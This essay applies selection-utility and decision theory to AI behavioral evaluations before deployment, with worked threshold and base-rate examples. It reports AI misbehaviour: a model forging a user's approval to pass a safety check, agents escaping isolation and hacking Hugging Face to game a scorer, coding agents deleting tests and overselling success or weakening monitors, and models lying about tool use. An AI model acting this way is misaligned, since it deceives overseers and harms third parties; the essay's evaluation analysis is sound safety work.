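# How Much Predictive Validity an AI Behavioral Evaluation Needs Before Deployment Decisions

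## What a behavioral evaluation can add to a deployment decision

A behavioral evaluation puts an AI model in set situations and scores what it does, to help predict how it will behave in use. Developers run these tests before releasing a model and use the results to help decide whether to deploy it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that current methods don't reliably assess what models can do or how they tend to behave. If a test only weakly predicts a model's later conduct, should passing it affect the decision to release the model?

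Employers have long faced the same question, because hiring tests, too, are rather weak predictors of job performance. Personnel psychologists answer it with selection utility analysis, which estimates how much a test improves an employer's decisions. Combined with decision theory, the general study of choice under uncertainty, this method also applies to AI models. Whether a pass should affect the deployment decision depends only partly on how well the evaluation predicts behavior.

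### Tests of conduct and tests of ability

A system card is a developer's published report on a new model and its testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model, describes a behavioral evaluation in which an AI "investigator" ran about 4,100 sessions with the model, working from about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenario descriptions. The investigator could play the user, write the model's standing instructions, give it tools and make up the tools' output, or rewind a conversation and try a different approach. A separate judge model then scored the transcripts on several dozen dimensions. One dimension, approval-gate bypass, covers cases where the model takes an action that requires human approval without getting it.

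Deployment conduct is what the model does in real use, and the same system card gives an example from Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal use. Fable 5.1 met a check that required the user's explicit approval for a destructive operation, and it got past the check by supplying a quotation that the user had never written. Monitoring found the model working around safety checks in this general way in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The audit's score on approval-gate bypass matters to a release decision only to the extent that it helps predict incidents like this one.

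Capability tests, unlike behavioral evaluations, measure whether a model can do a task when it tries. Anthropic reports their results separately, including those from benchmarks for finding software exploits. A single run can measure both capability and behavior. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automated monitor to read the full record of a model's reasoning and actions during its evaluations and mark any point where the model went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, so the marks reflect what the models tend to do, regardless of how they scored on the task.

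Capability scores and behavioral scores also relate differently to success. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) calls a model's systematic tendencies "propensities". In its framework, more capability never lowers a model's chance of success, but too much of a tendency can lower it as much as too little. In the paper's example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. A reckless model takes the chance of $500 and an overcautious one takes the $10, so only a model with a moderate level of caution chooses well.

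In one study, researchers pushed six families of models toward one extreme or the other and found that a propensity estimated on one benchmark predicted behavior on tasks outside it. Propensities and capabilities together predicted better than either did alone. This is decent evidence that behavioral measurement adds something to capability testing, which psychologists call incremental validity. But the study tested prediction from one test to another, and a deployment decision requires predicting behavior in real use.

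### Predictive validity and its neighbors

Predictive validity is how well evaluation results predict an AI system's behavior in deployment. The term comes from personnel testing, where *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship* (Allred, 1991) defines it as the relationship between test scores and an objective measure of performance. Two other properties of tests are easy to confuse with it.

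A test is reliable if it gives similar scores each time someone runs it on the same model. A test must be reliable to predict much, because unreliable scores are partly noise, but reliability isn't enough. For example, counting the letters in a model's name gives the same result every time, but that number doesn't predict how the model will behave.

A test has construct validity if it measures the trait it names. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses "construct" for an abstract property, such as trustworthiness, that nobody can observe directly. Construct validity fails when something other than the trait produces the score. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) gives the example of a model that recognizes a benchmark and looks up its answer key, so the score partly reflects skill at web research.

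An evaluation can have predictive validity without construct validity, or the reverse. A developer might discover that odd answers to some puzzle go along with trouble in deployment, without any idea what the puzzle measures. In the other direction, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that the Big Five, the standard personality inventory for humans and the dominant one in research on language models, predicts specific task behavior poorly. Questionnaires about the specific behavior predicted it substantially better under the right conditions of questioning. Predictive validity is what matters directly for a release decision, but construct validity is still useful because a correlation that nobody can explain gives little reason to expect the same correlation in the next model.

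A well-built test can have low predictive validity because, as Alan Chan of the research organization GovAI points out in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, users put a released model in a far greater range of circumstances than any laboratory can. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, compares this to a driving exam, which plenty of poor drivers have passed. The exam result is sound, but concluding that someone drives well requires separate evidence. Anthropic lists similar blind spots in its audit. Most sessions are in English, very long interactions get limited coverage, and flaws in the simulated computers can reveal to the model that the setting is not real.

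### Putting a number on prediction

The usual measure of predictive validity is the validity coefficient, r, the correlation between evaluation scores and a measure of deployment conduct. A correlation of 1 means the scores predict conduct perfectly along a straight line, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship. At r = 0.3, models that score one standard deviation worse than the mean on the test behave, on average, 0.3 standard deviations worse than the mean in deployment. The square of r is the share of the variation in conduct that the scores account for, here 9%.

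In Allred's invented data sets of 1,000 people each, 79% of people in the top band of test scores succeeded at the job when r = 0.52, compared with 14% in the bottom band. When r = 0.19, the figures were 67% and 41%. A coefficient of 0.3, which is not unusual for a hiring test, falls between these two, closer to the weaker one.

Suppose a developer's evaluation has r = 0.3. Before seeing any test results, the developer defines serious failure as the outcome that would make deployment a mistake and estimates its probability at 5%, which is the base rate. Both numbers are assumptions for illustration.

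It helps to imagine 1,000 models that look alike on everything the developer knows before the test. Fifty of them would fail seriously in use and 950 would be acceptable. The developer flags the 200 with the worst scores and passes the rest. If scores and conduct both follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.3 (strictly, a bivariate normal distribution), and serious failures are the worst 5% of conduct, the models fall out roughly like this:

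| Result | Would fail seriously | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Passed | 30 | 770 | 800 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The evaluation flags 20 of the 50 models that would fail seriously, a detection rate of 40%. It also flags 180 of the 950 acceptable models, a false-alarm rate of about 19%. It therefore misses most of the dangerous models, and 90% of the models it flags are acceptable.

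Counting correct decisions would be a poor way to judge this test, because the count treats a needless delay and a serious failure as equally bad, and hardly any developer believes they are. Flagging a bad model and passing a good one are both correct decisions, so a developer who followed the test would be correct 790 times in 1,000. A developer who ignored the test and released every model would be correct 950 times.

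A validity coefficient means little unless whoever reports it states which two things it relates. The 0.3 here relates two graded quantities, test score and conduct. If the developer correlates only the yes-or-no outcomes in the table (flagged or passed, failed or acceptable), the coefficient drops to about 0.11. A test that reached 0.3 on the yes-or-no outcomes would be far better, catching about 36 of the 50 failures with the same 200 flags.

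### From a test result to a probability

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is from a model that would fail seriously than from an acceptable one. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes a simple form with it:

odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

Of the 50 dangerous models, 30 pass (60%), as do 770 of the 950 acceptable ones (81%). The likelihood ratio for a pass is therefore 0.60 / 0.81, or about 0.74. The odds of serious failure before the test were 50 to 950, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 0.74 gives 0.039, or about 1 to 26, which is a probability of 3.75%. This matches the table, where 30 of the 800 models that passed would fail. A flag has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, which raises the probability to 10% by the same steps.

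Passing the evaluation lowers the estimated risk from 5% to 3.75%. This is a modest reduction, and whether it should change a deployment decision is a separate question.

### Why no single validity figure is enough

The example shows why there is no general cutoff for r above which a test is good enough to use.

The risk after a flag or a pass depends on the base rate, which is the share of models that would fail seriously. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, if only one model in 1,000 would fail seriously, a flag raises the risk to just 0.2%, so a developer can still be nearly certain that the model won't fail seriously. If 30% of models would fail, a pass leaves the risk at 24% and a flag raises it to just under half.

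The decision also depends on how bad it would be to release a model that fails seriously, and how bad it would be to hold back one that would have been acceptable. Together these determine the risk threshold, the probability of serious failure above which holding the model back is better than deploying it. The worse a failure would be relative to a needless delay, the lower the threshold.

The developer's threshold determines what it would do without the test, and so whether a result can change the decision. With a threshold of 4%, the developer in the example would hold the model back at the base rate of 5%. A pass lowers the risk to 3.75%, which makes release the better choice even though the test is weak. With a threshold of 7%, the developer would have released the model anyway, so a pass changes nothing, although a flag would stop the release. With a threshold of 1%, the developer should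 hold the model back whatever the result, and with a threshold of 25% it should release the model whatever the result, so a test with an r of 0.3 cannot affect either decision. A pass can justify a release only for a developer who would otherwise have held back. Personnel psychologists have known for decades that a test's usefulness depends on more than r, and the Taylor-Russell tables they use for hiring also take into account the base rate and the share of applicants accepted.

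Even with all of this fixed, r does not show which kinds of errors a test makes. Allred constructed two data sets with the same coefficient, 0.65, and the same proportion of correct decisions. In the first, almost nobody who passed went on to fail, but the test rejected many people who would have done well. In the second, the test rejected nobody who would have succeeded, but many who passed later failed. A developer worried about catastrophe would want the first kind of test and could do real damage by relying on the second. The developer could tell them apart by their detection and false-alarm rates, but not by the coefficient alone.

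A safety case is the place for a developer to set out and defend all of these quantities. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An evaluation result usually supports only one part of that argument. For example, in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which is structured similarly to a safety case, the alignment assessment is one of four supports for the third of eight numbered claims about the risk from misaligned models.

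## Setting the acceptable risk and the base rate before testing

A developer should set the risk threshold and the base rate before anyone sees a test result, because afterward everyone knows which numbers would allow the release. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) warn that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that a risk is acceptable, and they say that setting a limit in advance guards against this. They add that a company with a fixed limit may be tempted to understate its risk estimate instead. Writing down both the threshold and the base rate before testing leaves less room to adjust either the limit or the estimate to fit the result.

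Few developers state such a limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that most rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Some developers limit test scores instead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that requires its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on the MASK benchmark. A limit on a test score becomes a limit on risk only when someone has established how the score relates to what happens in use, because a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 does not by itself show how probable a serious failure is.

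### Writing down the decision

The simplest decision is whether to deploy the model to the public or hold it back, though a limited release is a third option. "Holding back" needs a definition, because a three-month delay and a canceled product cost very different amounts.

The serious failure needs a definition precise enough that two people looking at the same events would agree on whether it happened. In the running example, the failure is that the model breaks into another organization's computers without being told to, within 12 months of general release. Koessler and colleagues suggest borrowing a test of causation from law, namely whether the harm would have occurred without the model. They would also allow a rule that excludes indirect effects, such as harm to workers displaced by AI.

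The more kinds of failure a definition covers, the higher the threshold can reasonably be. US regulators once limited the risk from each of three hazards of a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast) to 30 in a million. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about as strict overall. A developer who split serious failure into ten independent kinds and accepted a 5% risk of each would accept a 40% risk that at least one occurs.

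The period a risk limit covers also matters. Aviation sets its limits per flight-hour and nuclear power per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues think 12 months may suit AI companies because it matches the business cycle. But a biological weapon can take several years to develop, so a 12-month limit would miss that harm.

A tiny risk per conversation adds up over many conversations. US aviation guidance limits failures that would prevent a safe landing to one per billion flight-hours. If a model had a one-in-a-billion chance of serious failure in each conversation, independent of the others, the probability of at least one serious failure would be 4.9% over 50 million conversations and 63% over a billion.

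Some harms, such as cyberattacks, already happen without the new model, and developers often count only the risk that the model adds. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers measure this added risk against different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. If each release is compared only with the one before it, total risk can rise substantially even if no single release looks dangerous. Developers should therefore choose one baseline and keep it across releases.

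### From gains and losses to a threshold

Suppose deploying an acceptable model gains b, deploying one that fails seriously loses L, and holding gives 0. If p is the probability of serious failure, then:

expected value of deploying = (1 − p) × b − p × L

Deploying beats holding when this is above zero, which means b must be greater than p × (b + L). Dividing both sides by b + L gives the risk threshold:

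deploy only if p < b / (b + L)

If the loss from a serious failure would be nine times the benefit of a good release (L = 9b), the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. If it would be 99 times the benefit (L = 99b), the threshold is 1%. The base rate in the running example is 5%, so without any test, a developer with the 10% threshold should release the model and one with the 1% threshold should hold it.

Medical decision theory has the same rule for deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. It goes back to Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues note in *The threshold model revisited* (2018) that doctors have not widely used it, because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from those doctors apply in practice. In their notation the threshold is 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a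 sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Holding a model back corresponds to treating the patient. It avoids a loss of L if the model would have failed and gives up b if it would not, so the two formulas are the same with L in place of B and b in place of H.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate L from the risk someone would accept. This helps because few people can put a figure on L directly. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008) gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Executives can likewise state the highest risk of serious failure at which they would release a model. If they say 10%, they are implying that a serious failure is only nine times as bad as a good release is good, and they can then consider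 whether they believe that.

Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the rule gives the wrong answer if the same outcome is counted in both the probability and the loss. Suppose 5% of models would attempt a break-in, one attempt in ten succeeds, and a successful one causes a loss of 90b. If the developer defines serious failure as an attempt, the probability is 5%, the average loss is about 9b and the threshold is about 10%. If it defines serious failure as a successful break-in, the probability is 0.5%, the loss is 90b and the threshold is about 1.1%. Under either definition, the probability is about half the threshold. But a developer who compared the 0.5% with the 10% would discount for failed attempts twice and conclude that the probability was a twentieth of the threshold.

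### Whose gains and losses count

The threshold depends on whose gains and losses the developer includes. Suppose L = 99b when everyone affected is counted, so the threshold is 1%. If the developer keeps the whole gain but bears only a tenth of the loss, its L is 9.9b and its threshold is 9.2%. At a base rate of 5%, releasing the model has an expected value of about +0.5b for the developer and −4b for everyone together.

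A developer's threshold differs from society's when the share of the gain it keeps differs from the share of the loss it bears. If it kept a tenth of the gain and bore a tenth of the loss, it would arrive at the same 1% as everyone else. Developers pass much of the gain on to users, and Koessler and colleagues note that the value of a scientific advance may never show up in a company's revenue. But revenue taken from a rival is a gain to the developer and not to society. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so once a failure is bad enough to bankrupt it, any further damage falls entirely on others. A developer's own threshold will therefore almost certainly be too high for the worst failures.

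This is a good reason for someone other than the developer to set the threshold. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives to do so than companies. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates and says that self-certification cannot replace it. It adds that some uses, such as emergency response, have no accident record from which to derive a rate. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds no widely agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable. It describes California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as requiring developers to specify measurable thresholds for catastrophic risk, which leaves the choice of number to them.

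Copying another industry's number doesn't settle what risk is acceptable, because those numbers vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable probabilities ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Until a regulator chooses a threshold, a developer can calculate one from its own gains and losses and another from everyone's, publish both, and use the lower.

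### Delay and harm that cannot be undone

Holding a model back can have drawbacks beyond the lost gain. It may tie up staff or leave users with an older, less reliable model. If these drawbacks amount to d, holding is worth −d instead of 0, and the threshold rises to (b + d) / (b + L). With L = 9b and d = 0.5b, it rises from 10% to 15%. The drawbacks can be large. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for deployment. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

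A temporary hold usually lowers the threshold, though. Suppose the model would earn b over 12 months, and a three-month hold would show for certain whether it is acceptable. Holding the model loses a quarter of b if it is acceptable, and avoids losing L if it isn't, because the developer then cancels it. With L = 9b, the threshold for releasing now instead of waiting is 0.25 / 9.25, or 2.7%. So at a base rate of 5%, the developer should wait if it can, but should release the model if the only alternative is to cancel it. The case for waiting is weaker if the hold would reveal less.

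Developers sometimes argue that holding back a model achieves nothing because a rival will release a similar one anyway. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. At most, the argument justifies not counting harm that the rival's model actually would have caused.

Irreversible harm lowers the threshold by raising L. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off after the first incident, but once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it can't stop other people from running the model. If L is 9b for one incident and 99b for a series that nobody can stop, publishing the weights lowers the threshold for the same model from 10% to 1%.

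Some regulators set stricter limits than expected value requires. The Dutch nuclear authority's limit falls a hundredfold each time the number of deaths rises tenfold, from one in 100,000 per year for 10 deaths to one in 10 million for 100. If the authority weighed only expected deaths, the limit would fall tenfold. Koessler and colleagues favor a larger margin of safety when the harm is more serious or harder to reverse. A developer can add such a margin by setting its threshold below b / (b + L), and it should state how far below.

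### When the loss could be catastrophic

As L grows, the threshold shrinks toward zero. It is 0.1% when L is about 1,000 times b, and one in a million when L is about a million times b. If a model might contribute to a catastrophe such as human extinction, it is hard to set an upper limit on L. If L were unlimited, any probability of that loss above zero would rule out release. And if holding the model back also carried some tiny chance of an unlimited loss, the two expected values could not be compared.

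The objection matters even when the loss is finite. Nobody can estimate a one-in-a-million risk from a few dozen past releases, and a developer who is unsure whether L is 1,000 or 1,000,000 times b cannot set a usable threshold. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions with high uncertainty, partly because it handles unquantifiable harms badly.

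One alternative is to choose the option whose worst outcome is less bad. Losing L is worse than gaining nothing, so this rule always leads to holding, whether the probability of failure is 5% or one in a trillion. No test result could change the decision. The rule also assumes that holding is harmless, but a model kept off the market might have found the security flaw that a criminal later used.

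A precautionary rule is more moderate. When the possible harm is grave or irreversible, the developer must show that the model is safe, and any doubt counts against release. The developer could compare the threshold with the top of its range of risk estimates, not the middle. Robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risk, similarly tests each option against many plausible futures, but Ziosi and colleagues caution that its suitability for frontier AI is largely untested.

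The best reply to the objection is to treat catastrophic failures separately. British nuclear regulation sets a fixed ceiling, treating a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between such limits, safety regulation usually requires operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. AI developers could likewise face a fixed ceiling on the risk of catastrophic failure, whatever the commercial gain, and use b / (b + L) for failures whose damage they can roughly bound. The break-in in the running example belongs to the second group if its damage is limited.

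### Estimating the base rate from past releases

The base rate should come from what happened with similar models, which statisticians call a reference class. The class might be every model the developer has released, every leading model from any company, or only models that can work for hours with access to a computer. A narrow class resembles the new model more closely but contains fewer cases. Anthropic's risk report also draws on experience with earlier models.

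The obvious estimate is the number of failures, k, divided by the number of releases, n. If there were no failures this gives 0%, which no developer should believe after 18 releases. Two standard corrections avoid the problem:

Laplace's rule: (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Jeffreys' rule: (k + 0.5) / (n + 1)

Laplace's rule follows from treating every failure rate between 0% and 100% as equally probable before looking at the record. Jeffreys' rule starts with more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. The results for a few invented records are:

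| Releases | Serious failures | Simple share | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| 18 | 0 | 0% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| 18 | 1 | 5.6% | 10.0% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 0 | 0% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 1 | 2.0% | 3.8% | 2.9% |

The 5% in the running example could therefore come from 18 comparable releases without a serious failure. This is weak evidence, because two reasonable rules for estimating the rate from a clean record give answers that differ by nearly a factor of two. Even if the true rate were 15%, there would still be about a 1 in 19 chance of seeing no serious failures in 18 releases.

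The 18 releases may also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because successive versions of a model share training data and methods and so are not independent trials. If the releases came from six families of near-identical models, counting six cases would be safer, and Laplace's rule would give a base rate of 12.5%. A model with a clean record three months after release also shouldn't count as a full success, because it hasn't completed its 12 months.

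Some failures also go unnoticed. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Greg Casar says that, by the company's own account, an incident in April 2026 went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. If half of all serious failures are never detected, 18 releases with no known serious failures give an estimate of about 10% under Laplace's assumptions, twice the original figure.

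### Whether a new model belongs with its predecessors

All these estimates assume that the next model resembles the earlier ones, but a more capable model might not. A model that can't find a way out of its test environment will have a clean record even if it is inclined to escape, so that record is little evidence of how a successor that can find a way out will behave. Longer tasks and more access also create opportunities for failure that earlier models never had.

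OpenAI's account of its July incident describes changes of this kind. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, the model increasingly probed the computer systems around it, and agents communicated without permission more often. Some agents turned to riskier strategies when they put more reasoning effort into a task.

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. It was also less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer detected gains in ability. Without a measure of how much a new model differs from earlier ones, a developer can't tell how well their record applies to it.

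A crude remedy is to give old releases less weight. If each of the 18 counts as half a case, Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 9.1% instead of 5%. The choice of one half is a judgment, and the developer should say so. The developer could also lower the estimate, since a new model may have had better safety training than its predecessors. But a developer who does this should have evidence that the training changed behavior in use.

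### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report from the evaluation group METR, describes how about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software store. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

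Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Nobody had told them to attack the company, and some recognized that they had no authorization.

This happened during an internal test, so it was not a serious failure of a released model as the running example defines one. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the safeguards were weaker than those on its public products. In a later test using the same tasks, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

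But the other 5% or so of the agents were GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly deployed model, and some of them copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The hundredfold reduction also doesn't show that the base rate is low, because it was measured on one set of tasks, while the base rate is the probability of at least one serious failure in a year of use. If the risk per task fell from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, ten million such tasks would still produce about 100 incidents. Most users don't set impossible hacking tasks, so the true figure could be far lower, but nobody has measured it.

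The event's effect on the base rate depends on how the developer counts it. If the developer leaves it out, the record stays at 0 failures in 18 models, and Laplace's rule gives a base rate of 5%. If the developer counts it as a failure of GPT-5.6 Sol, and that model is one of the 18, the estimate rises to 10%. Under Jeffreys' rule, the same change raises the estimate from 2.6% to 7.9%.

If the developer widens the reference class to include internal models so that the event counts, the number of cases has to grow as well. With one failure among 50 released and internal models, Laplace's rule gives 3.8%, which is lower than the estimate before the event. The developer would also have to look for other failures in the wider class. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had similar incidents and that METR documented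 dozens more across the major AI companies. Many may have been too minor to count, but if four were serious, the record would be 5 failures in 50 and the estimate 11.5%. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the break-in was part of a broader pattern, so the number of failures can't be determined from their report.

A developer should use a range rather than pick whichever of these figures suits it. The strict count is a fair basis for the low end, and the count that includes the break-in belongs toward the high end.

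### Carrying a range of base rates forward

For the running example, a reasonable range is 2.5% to 15%, with 5% as the central estimate. The bottom is roughly Jeffreys' rule with a clean record of 18 releases. The top allows for missed failures, related models and the chance that the clean record was luck. With the detection and false-alarm rates of the example evaluation (40% and about 19%), the range carries through like this:

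| Base rate | Risk after a pass | Risk after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| 5% | 3.75% | 10% |
| 10% | 7.6% | 19% |
| 15% | 11.6% | 27% |

A developer with a 1% risk threshold should hold the model in every row, so it doesn't need to settle the base rate. With a 10% threshold, the decision depends heavily on the base rate. At a base rate of 2.5%, the developer should release the model even after a flag, and at 15% it should hold the model even after a pass. The test result can change the decision only at base rates between those two. At 5%, a flag raises the risk to exactly 10%.

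An expected-value calculation uses the average of the range, which can differ from the central estimate. A developer who weighted the table's four base rates equally would get an average of 8.1%, higher than the central estimate of 5% because the range extends further above 5% than below it. A precautionary developer would compare its threshold with the 15% base rate.

The top of the base-rate range is six times the bottom, while a pass lowers the risk by only about a quarter. A developer with a 10% threshold may therefore learn more from investigating past incidents than from running this evaluation.

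## Measuring how well an evaluation predicts conduct in deployment

The r = 0.3 in the running example is an assumption, and a real developer would have to measure it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Define the conduct that the evaluation should predict, precisely enough to count it.
2. Before release, write down a forecast and freeze it.
3. After release, apply the same measure to real use.
4. Compare the forecast with the result, and with what the developer would have predicted without the evaluation.

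OpenAI completed all four steps for one model, GPT-5.4, in 2026, and made similar forecasts in hindsight for two earlier models. The forecasts correlated very closely with what happened, but for GPT-5.4 they were no better overall than assuming it would behave like the previous model.

### Defining conduct that someone can count

In the running example, a serious failure is a break-in at another organization within 12 months of release. If none of 18 past releases had one, the outcome never varies, so the developer can't calculate its correlation with evaluation results. The developer has to measure something more common that probably goes along with break-ins, such as the share of sessions in which the model gets around an access restriction without permission. It can then test how well the evaluation predicts this lesser misconduct, but it still has to assume that the misconduct is linked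 to break-ins.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) shows how to count conduct of this kind. Zhang's team at the research organization Transluce examined about 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff and systems. The team looked for two behaviors, overselling success and monitor evasion. In one case of overselling, an agent reported that it had converted a set of software tests after deleting one it could not get to work. In monitor evasion, an agent weakens the checks on its work without the user's permission.

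An AI judge read each transcript against a written rubric and recorded whether the behavior occurred, whether it was a close call and whether the case was severe. A case was severe if it was flagrant (blatant and persistent, or showing malicious intent) or consequential, such as pushing unreviewed code into a live product. In SWE-chat, 1.9% of sessions had severe monitor evasion and 1.8% had severe overselling. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%.

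The gap between the two sources matters for validating a test, because conduct depends heavily on who is using the agent and for what. An evaluation can therefore predict a model's behavior well for one group of users and badly for another. Zhang also cautions against comparing models with these data, because each model handled a different, nonrandom set of sessions. A developer who correlated test scores with such rates would partly be measuring which users had picked which model. Assigning users to models at random, or giving every model the same conversations, could avoid this.

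### Simulating a release before it happens

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write a new reply in place of the original. Another AI model graded each new reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior, including sexual content, extremism, inventing facts and lying about using tools. If the grader flagged 25 replies in 100,000, the forecast for real use was 25 per 100,000.

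This has an advantage over handwritten tests because the conversations cover whatever users bring up. The new model also seems to suspect a test about as rarely as it does in real traffic. But the method covers only one reply per conversation, and the main study left out business customers, OpenAI's coding agent, outside software that calls the models directly, and any conversation with an attached file. The forecasts therefore apply to ordinary chat, where a break-in like the one in the running example is least likely to start.

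The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, released between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team made its forecasts in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, it publicly registered its forecasts, scoring rule and baselines on March 6, 2026, before the release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so the forecasts could not have been fitted to them. For GPT-5.4, the study evaluates the April forecasts, which did not exist when OpenAI decided to release the model.

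To measure conduct in deployment, the team ran the same grader on conversations from a two-week window that started seven days after release. Fixing the window in advance matters because misbehavior rates vary from week to week.

### How accurate the forecasts were

An evaluation can most easily forecast whether a behavior will become more or less common. The study compared simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a standard test for nine kinds of disallowed content, made of real prompts that had caused trouble for earlier models. Across three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

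Simulation clearly did better on large changes, but this result somewhat overstates its advantage. A developer can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 cases, large and small, simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses on large changes were for extremism, where the test found essentially no unsafe replies from any model and so could not predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, simulation was right on 9 of the 10 large changes and the challenging prompts on 7. The challenging prompts were also never designed to forecast rates, and OpenAI warns in the system card for GPT-5.4 that their error rates don't represent average use.

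Simulation also gives an actual rate, which is more useful to a developer with a risk threshold than a direction. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger than that. Some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies, were:

| Behavior | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
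|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did impressively well on the first row, predicting the rate of lying about tools to within 5% even though that rate tripled. The worst miss in the study is in the last row, calculator hacking, where a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. This became three times as common, at 21 times the forecast rate, when the simulation had predicted it would nearly disappear.

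To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Since the model and the mix of conversations were now the same, any remaining gap between simulated and real rates had to come from the simulated environment. This gap explained most of the largest errors. Without it, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that it ran the model through different software than ChatGPT uses, and says it has since fixed this.

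The same simulation would have exposed calculator hacking before it first appeared, in GPT-5.1, if someone had run it in time. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behavior and was found in hindsight. A method that is good at revealing problems can still be poor at estimating how often they will occur.

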